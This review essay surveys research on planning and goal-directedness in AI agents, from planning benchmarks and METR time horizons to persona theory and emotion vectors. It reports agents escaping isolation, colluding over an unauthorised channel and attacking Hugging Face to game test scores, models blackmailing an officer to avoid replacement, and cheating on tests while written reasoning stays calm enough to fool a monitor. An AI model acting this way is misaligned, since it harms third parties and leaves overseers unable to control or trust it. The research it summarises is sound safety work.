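None of these studies shows that a network's plans serve a lasting goal. In Ma and Rui's experiments, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, and nothing suggests that the plan lasted beyond the couplet. The mechanisms also seem task-specific. In one Gemma model, the components that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, and Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe piecemeal abilities that a model acquires where they improve its training score. This looks more like Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness than a single search process with one objective. Hanna and Ameisen found little of the complex planning a model would need to pursue a secret aim, but they recommend watching for it as models grow.

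Researchers have more to look for in a language model that acts over many steps than in one that writes a couplet. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) decodes multi-step plans from a model that navigates a grid. Hanna and Ameisen suggest searching for a hidden goal by starting from a broad action, such as refusing a request or making a particular recommendation, and tracing which internal features produced it. If the same features repeatedly produced different actions in unrelated tasks, and changing them redirected all of those actions together, a lasting goal would be a much better explanation than a collection of separate skills.

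## How well today's AI agents plan and pursue goals

Researchers test how well AI agents find plans, complete long tasks, and persist toward goals that someone has set. These are easy to confuse, but good results on one kind of test don't guarantee good results on the others. For example, an agent that finds excellent plans may still give up at the first setback. Evidence of a plan inside a network also doesn't show how well the system plans or how hard it works toward a goal.

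### Formal planning problems

A formal planning problem gives the solver a complete description of a small world: the objects in it, the available actions, what each action requires and changes, the starting situation and the goal. For example, the goal may be to get a parcel from Paris to London using a truck that can drive only between connected cities. A program can check whether any proposed plan reaches the goal. *Classical planners* are programs written to solve such problems.

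For several years, studies found that language models failed at even simple planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, against three classical planners. Two of these, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 360 new problems, 45 of each of eight kinds, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. Some of these problems had up to 477 blocks to stack and plans of more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most 5 blocks and 16 steps in a popular earlier test.

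The models had to solve the problems without any tools. The researchers then replaced every name in the problems with a random string, so that names like "drive" no longer hinted at what the actions did. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which never uses their meanings.

| System | Type | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
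| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is small, and it did better on four of the eight kinds of problem and worse on the other four. It solved all 45 problems of one kind, in which plans repeat the same few actions, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But it solved only 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The gap between generations of models is much larger. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably improved so much on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI trained it specifically on problems that require reasoning.

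Recognising familiar puzzles can't explain most of Gemini's success. Its written reasoning shows that when the names were replaced with random ones, it still often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle, including Sokoban, from their structure alone. But the change reduced the number of problems it solved by the same amount, 7 in total, among the kinds it recognised as among the kinds it didn't.

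A high score doesn't show that a model compares many possible plans. When Gemini had to rearrange stacks of blocks, it often put every block on the table and then built the new stacks. This always works but usually takes more steps than necessary, and the test accepted any valid plan. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners remain far better at finding the shortest plan. They also typically need only seconds on a single processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. But even a simple method requires a model to keep track of the situation over many steps, and one of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

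These tests also cover only part of what a planner does, because the problem description supplies the world model and the goal, much as AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules of chess. An agent acting in the real world has to find out for itself which actions are available and what they lead to.

### The length of task an agent can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, tests models on tasks that are closer to a job. It runs each model as a *language-model agent*, which means a program lets the model use tools, see the results and act again. The agents write software, train machine-learning models and solve cybersecurity problems.

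METR expresses the results as a *time horizon*. It first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*]

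where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and *s* equal to 1, the agent has a 33 per cent chance on a 4-hour task and an 80 per cent chance on a 30-minute task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a 2-hour horizon may work for less than 2 hours. Its chance of success on a particular 2-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

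The 2026 values are much higher but much less certain. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The main reason, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, is that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot.

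Cheating makes this worse. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to cheat on the tests, so its horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
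| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The results are steadier where METR has more data. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the uncertainty of the old ones.

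A tenfold increase in time horizon represents more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Beyond that range, longer tasks are steadily harder. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

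METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can usually check the result. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show the same gap. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time in the company's own work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

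METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update. One new task was to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

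Even an accurate time horizon would be only indirect evidence of planning. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another problem. An agent could get through many hours of this by responding to one error message at a time, without predicting the next. An agent may also succeed because it already knows how to write the program. Agents' speed suggests that this is common, since METR says they often write code in one go where people work step by step. Failure is also weak evidence of poor planning, because an agent with a good plan may not know how to carry out one of its steps.

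A time horizon is also different from the planning horizon that gave the machine in the switch-off example a reason to disable the switch. An agent that can do a task that takes a person 16 hours may finish it in a fraction of that time and give no weight to anything that happens afterwards.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

A system that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may not have tried very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

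goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A weaker model whose abilities allow only 16 cm scores 1 if it builds 16 cm.

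To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately. In the tower task, the model had to measure blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall with an instrument whose typical error was 10 per cent of the height. For an 8 cm block, averaging 16 readings reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to about 0.2 cm. The researchers asked each model just to estimate the height of a block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully when building as it had in this test.

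Other tasks required models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and sometimes also to build them. During building, the environment had a 20 per cent chance of replacing an action with a random one and a 20 per cent chance of inserting a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not, and built a worse tower than it could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. In one test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but most of the gap between its results and its abilities remained.

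The models ranked in a fairly similar order across tasks, including one that tested whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model, not only of the task. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that separating ability from willingness could help with some of their problem cases, such as the mouse and the black hole.

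A model that scores low may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The model may then be trading the assigned goal against the goal of finishing quickly. The tests cover only the goal in the instructions, so they would not reveal any other goal the model had.

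The models also date from early 2025 or before. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to 2026 agents.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues tested a language model's behaviour and also searched for plans inside it. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published, to move through mazes to a goal square. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. The mazes were square grids, 7 to 15 cells on a side, and ranged from open floors to dense networks of walls.

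On the open floors, every move was on a shortest path to the goal, but in the densest mazes only about two thirds were. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model responded to the goal's location rather than just favouring a learned direction such as "right and down".

The researchers then blocked the only route with a locked door, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The model could therefore pursue one thing as a means to another, although the instructions had explained what the key and the door were for.

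When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

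The model could see the whole maze and had no door to open, so it didn't need the key to reach its goal. This makes its detour for the key hard to explain as acquiring a resource in case it turns out to be useful. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode its instructions. If so, the detour is an example of messy goal-directedness, in which a habit interferes with pursuing the goal.

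The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to find out what it represented internally. The best probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the cells. It placed the model and the goal less than two cells from their true positions on average, even in the largest mazes, but was much worse at locating walls. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe reconstructed.

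Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves at once. Using activations recorded before the model wrote out its reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and all of the first five right 7.3 per cent of the time. Guessing at random among four directions would get five moves right about 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is an easy standard to beat because a route through a maze often repeats the same move. After the reasoning, the probe predicted the first move better (66.5 per cent) but long sequences worse, and the map was harder to recover from the activations. By then, the model may have been mainly computing its next move.

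All of this evidence comes from decoding the model's activations. When the researchers patched activations to change where the model or the goal appeared to be, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Patching single layers at the points where the probes worked had no effect. So the experiments don't establish that the model used the maps and plans that the probes recovered.

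### Inconsistent errors

The usual argument about misaligned planners assumes that a system with the wrong goal will pursue it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether AI systems fail in this way, or whether their failures are too inconsistent to serve any goal.

They divide a system's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the system's average result and the right one. *Variance* measures how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose that three systems each try twice to bring a room to 20 degrees:

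| Results of the two attempts | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 and 23 degrees | 9 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| 17 and 23 degrees | 0 | 9 | 100 per cent |
| 21 and 25 degrees | 9 | 4 | 31 per cent |

The first system behaves as if it had the wrong target, while the second is right on average but unreliable. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column *error-incoherence*, and they measured it with versions of this formula for multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen-3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question.

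Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is only partly because hard questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, errors were more incoherent in the longer half than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen-3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less coherent, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, and they seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving toward it.

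A system can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If bias² falls from 60 to 4 and variance falls from 40 to 16, the incoherent share of the error doubles from 40 to 80 per cent, even though both kinds of error have shrunk.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, a long, secret plan would be harder to carry out, because slips, like prediction errors, build up over many steps. In Carlsmith's framework, a system is dangerous only if it is consistent enough to carry out the plan it chooses, and the Hägele study gives some reason to doubt that current models are that consistent on hard tasks.

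But agents can correct many of their mistakes. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't do this with actions in the world, because it can't undo them and try again. It can, however, observe what went wrong and revise its plan. The researchers expect other kinds of correction to reduce incoherence too. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced it slightly in most cases.

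The study also compares separate attempts, which may hide steady pursuit of a goal within each one. For example, an agent might pick one of two harmful aims at random at the start of every run and then pursue it with great skill. Its results would vary widely between runs, so it would score as incoherent even though it optimised effectively in every run.

Most importantly, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that what they scored did not differ meaningfully from what they wanted. Russell's warning concerns cases where the two do differ. Hägele and colleagues worry that a badly chosen training objective would cause most of the errors in more capable models, because errors from variance and from failing to learn the objective would shrink while those from the faulty objective remained.

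### The agents' aims in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with reduced safeguards when agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

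METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

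This behaviour fits the argument from planning better than it fits a story about rebellion. The agents' apparent goal, a passing score, was narrow and came from the test itself. They sought information, access to other systems and help from other agents as means to that score, even when they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The agents also thought that the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. Like the navigation program with the wrong estimate of a traffic jam, they based their plan on a mistaken model of the situation, and they could have met their goal with much simpler cheating.

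Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others, and a wish to pass doesn't explain this. Some of these agents believed their own results were already spoiled, so they may have had little to lose, but they may also have adopted the group's success as a goal.

The incident is evidence that current agents can be steady enough to pursue an aim together for days, but it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The agents that communicated were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and they included copies of an experimental model that the company called highly persistent. Activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their account of the motives is less certain than their account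 of the attack.

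## Whether training on human writing makes human traits matter again

Some agents in the Hugging Face attack put their own results at risk to help the others. A wish to pass the test doesn't explain this, but people who feel part of a group often make such sacrifices. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to play a character in conversation, so they may have picked up human ways of acting as well as writing. If so, we might predict a current model's behaviour better by asking what a person in its position would do than by working out which plan best serves its goal.

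### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out this view, drawing on earlier work by a writer known as Janus. To turn a language model into a chat program, a developer puts a hidden introduction before the conversation, describing a helpful assistant and giving samples of how it talks. The program then plays the part of that assistant, in the sense that it writes the most likely continuation, which is whatever an assistant of that description would say.

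The role a model plays can change during a conversation, because everything the user types becomes part of the text that the model continues. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on a version of GPT-4, threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the rejected lover and the AI that attacks people to protect itself are both familiar figures in fiction. A suitable prompt can lead a model to play either one.

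Shanahan and colleagues think that a language model starts a conversation with many possible characters, which the conversation gradually narrows down, whereas a human actor knows the part in advance. Something similar happens when a user asks a chat program to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the program only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the program generate its answer again, it may name a different object that also fits.

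On this account, the underlying model is "role-play all the way down", with no goals of its own and no true self behind the character. But a character with access to email can do real harm, and Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does then begins to look unimportant. That difference matters little to Carlsmith's argument, which needs only a system whose behaviour we can predict from a goal. A model that plays a schemer well enough to send emails that serve the schemer's goal meets that standard while it stays in character, though the role-play account gives a reason to doubt that it will do so for long.

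### How a model takes on a persona

Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing models that had only been through *pre-training*, in which they learn to predict text. Companies now train their models much further before releasing them. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that this *post-training* mostly refines one of the characters the model can already play.

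In one example, a model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To do this well, the model has to represent what each character wants and knows. Pre-training on many such texts teaches it to simulate a wide variety of people and fictional characters, or *personas*. Post-training then rewards helpful and honest replies, which makes the model's representation of one persona, the Assistant, more definite.

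This theory explains some otherwise puzzling experiments. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. According to Marks and colleagues, the training gave the model evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose that the model starts with a 98 per cent probability that the Assistant is an honest programmer and 2 per cent that it is a malicious one. An honest programmer writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one 50 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of insecure code raises the probability of malice to

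(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

An honest programmer would also write insecure code if the user asked for it, so an example containing that request would be no evidence of malice. In the experiments, adding such a request to the training examples prevented the wider misbehaviour. This is hard to explain by looking only at which outputs the training rewards, because the code is essentially the same with or without the request. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that post-training only updates probabilities in this way.

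The characters a model draws on include fictional machines. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's post-training encouraged it.

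Studies of models' internal activity also provide evidence. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Marks and colleagues describe a related study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the internal feature that best controlled the wider misbehaviour was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters.

The theory is harder to test when models behave in ways that no person would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then yes, and apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a convincing chemist. They may be right, but if every strange answer is treated as a failed portrayal, very little evidence could count against the theory.

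### Blackmail in tests of AI agents

In 2025, Anthropic reported a series of tests of what it called *agentic misalignment*, in which a model independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant named Alex at a fictional company. The company's emails show that another AI system is about to replace Alex and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an extramarital affair. The model can then threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the replacement.

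*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces part of an Anthropic report, which found that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. They resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion, and wrote that it knew of no such case in real use.

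Critics have called such experiments artificial because they practically invite the model to misbehave. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only in hindsight. He cites an experiment that used real training environments. Claude cheated on tasks after being told not to, apparently concluded that it must be a bad person, and went on to misbehave in other ways.

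His reply is a good reason to take the tests seriously as a warning, but it doesn't explain why the models chose blackmail. The tests present the affair and the model's replacement together, as a thriller might. The models could have been planning how to avoid replacement, or continuing the story in the way the plot suggested.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers at Anthropic later examined what happens inside a model during this kind of test. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. They recorded the model's activations on the stories and calculated

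emotion vector = average activations for one emotion's stories − average activations across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how strongly the model's activations matched each vector at any point, or use a vector to steer the model.

To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional words, the researchers told the model that someone had taken the painkiller Tylenol. They varied only the number of milligrams between prompts. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

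The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone defraud elderly people, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity the model had chosen over an alternative half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile".

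Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of scenarios like Alex's. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided to threaten the officer, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" led to outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

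Other emotions had less obvious effects. A moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant.

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure and spiked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Adding the vector increased cheating, and in some cases the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

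Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns *functional emotions* and say the patterns do not imply that the model feels anything. They also found no sign of a lasting mood stored in the model's activity. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage, such as a character's emotion when the model is writing a story. The model can still look back at earlier parts of a conversation, and may keep track of someone's emotional state that way.

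A replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, *Gemotions*, points in the same direction but found much smaller effects:

| Change to the model's activations | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Subtract "calm" | 91 per cent |
| Add "desperate" | 89 per cent |
| None | 86 per cent |
| Add "calm" | 82 per cent |

The starting rate of 86 per cent left little room for an increase. A 3-point difference is also hard to distinguish from chance without about a thousand runs of each kind. Even with "calm" added, the model chose blackmail in most runs, so at this strength the vector explains only a small part of its behaviour.

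According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, people on social media accused Anthropic of treating a machine as human. Anthropic answers that "desperate" names a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects. This is a reasonable defence of using the word to make predictions. But desperate characters in stories are usually short of time and options as well as upset, so the pattern may also represent those circumstances.

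### Three explanations of the same act

Alex's blackmail could have at least three causes. It might follow from a goal, as in the switch-off example, because an assistant that someone replaces can't finish its work. The model might be imitating stories about machines that fight for survival. Or an emotion-like state might push it toward drastic action. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the scenario:

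| Change to the scenario | If the act follows from a goal | If the model imitates stories | If an emotion-like state drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goal*: the new system will do the same work equally well | Blackmail stops, because replacement no longer harms the goal | Little change, since the plot is the same | Little change while the situation still seems desperate |
| *Threat*: the company will keep the assistant, but the officer blocks its task | Blackmail continues if it would remove the obstacle | Blackmail falls, because the usual reason for a machine's revolt is missing | Blackmail falls if the model now represents less desperation |
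| *Wording*: the emails give the same facts in dull, routine language | No change | Blackmail falls, because the text reads less like a thriller | Blackmail falls if the wording makes the model calmer |

Models often act differently from one run to the next, so a fair comparison would need many runs of each version. Changing the goal is especially informative, because if the model still turned to blackmail, something besides its task would have to explain it.

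The steering experiments seem to favour the third explanation, because they changed the blackmail rate while the goal, the threat and the wording stayed the same. But a planner could respond the same way if steering changed its beliefs. If it estimates that a polite appeal has a 50 per cent chance of saving it and blackmail 40 per cent, it will make the appeal. If steering towards "desperate" lowers its estimate for the appeal to 30 per cent, it will switch to blackmail with its goal unchanged.

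The result with anger is harder to explain as planning, because a planner that wanted to keep its job wouldn't throw away its only leverage. But researchers had to steer the model into an unusual state to get this result, so it may reveal little about what happens without steering. Emotion also leaves something unexplained, because a desperate assistant could beg instead, and recognising that the officer's secret gives it power over him takes some reasoning about means and ends.

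The explanations can also all be true at once. A model may draw a character from fiction, an emotion-like state may make that character more willing to consider a drastic option, and the model may then plan how to carry it out. This combination is an example of Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness.

### Amodei's doubts and the effect of more training

Amodei uses findings like these to criticise the usual argument that AI will seek power. As he describes it, the argument is that training on many different tasks teaches a model that power helps with nearly all of them, so it will seek power everywhere, including over people. He objects that this assumes the model focuses obsessively on a single narrow goal. In his view, models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pre-training, and post-training selects among them more than it creates a new goal. Post-training can also teach a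 model how to carry out its tasks, so it doesn't have to work out every method for itself and settle on seeking power.

Readers disagree about whether anyone holds the view Amodei attacks. A comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, defends him against the charge of attacking a straw man. Amodei's objection applies to predictions that every capable system will maximise one objective. It is much weaker against Carlsmith, whose planners can have many goals that change with the situation and needn't maximise anything.

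Amodei rejects the claim that reasoning from first principles shows misalignment to be inevitable or even probable, but he still regards it as a real risk. He expects models to go on developing strange behaviours, some of which will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might rebel because it was trained on many stories in which machines rebel, or decide that people deserve to die for what they have done to animals. It might even have a power-hungry personality, like people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they could achieve by it.

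One reply to Amodei is that traits inherited from human writing may fade as developers train models more heavily on results. AlphaZero became a superhuman player by training on wins and losses, with no human examples to imitate. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any persona.

Marks and colleagues also give a reason to expect personas to last. Training tends to reuse what a network already has, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can use that ability to pursue the goals that post-training rewards. Companies greatly increased post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory became a worse guide to models' behaviour, though they say this is an impression and not a measurement.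 The agents that broke into Hugging Face to get a passing score look more like products of training on results than of a persona, but we can't tell from the incident alone where their aim came from.

A system could also have an aim that none of its personas shares. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, and it might learn to answer as Bob whenever the subject comes up. Neither persona lies, because Bob doesn't know and Alice never gets the question, but the system as a whole misleads the user in a way that studying only the two personas would not reveal.

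Marks and colleagues found a hint that a model's preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the model would get a probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before post-training, the same model gave the two results about equal probability in many versions of this test. The Assistant's preferences may carry over into everything the model writes, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own.

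### Unnecessary for danger but useful for prediction

According to the argument from planning, an AI can be dangerous without having human traits. This is a claim about what is possible, and nothing found in Claude counts against it, since the machine in the switch-off example needed no emotion-like states. But human traits are still relevant to predicting how present models behave. If adding a representation of desperation changes how often a model turns to blackmail, someone who knows about that representation can make better predictions than someone who knows only the model's task.

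Human traits can also create dangers. Marks and colleagues warn that a model might portray the Assistant as resentful if its training suggests that people have mistreated it, whether or not it is conscious. A resentful or power-hungry character might try to take control without first working out that control would help with its task, so this danger would remain even if developers removed every instrumental reason for seeking power.

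The right remedy for bad behaviour in an AI system depends on its cause. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave better. This could help a great deal if models imitate the AI systems described in their training text. It would do less for a planner that already had a goal and recognised that people were an obstacle to it, because changing its behaviour would require changing its goal or its circumstances.

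Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in the "desperate" vector as an early warning. It advises against training models to hide emotional language, because they might learn to conceal the emotional state without losing it. In the programming tests, a monitor that read only the model's calm written reasoning could have missed the desperation behind the cheating, while one that read its activations might have caught it. Neither monitor would detect a system that chose blackmail only because it predicted that blackmail would work, without any sign of desperation.

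## Whether AI can be useful without planning toward goals

If planning toward goals is what would make advanced AI dangerous, a system that is just as intelligent but doesn't pursue goals should be safer. Researchers have proposed several such systems, as well as a way of training agents that gives them less reason to plan ahead. These proposals reduce the danger only if people would choose such systems over more capable agents and nobody can easily turn them into agents.

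### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for AI that is useful without pursuing goals in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He complained that the institute neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, in which his example of a tool is Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can but does not seek to maximise any utility.

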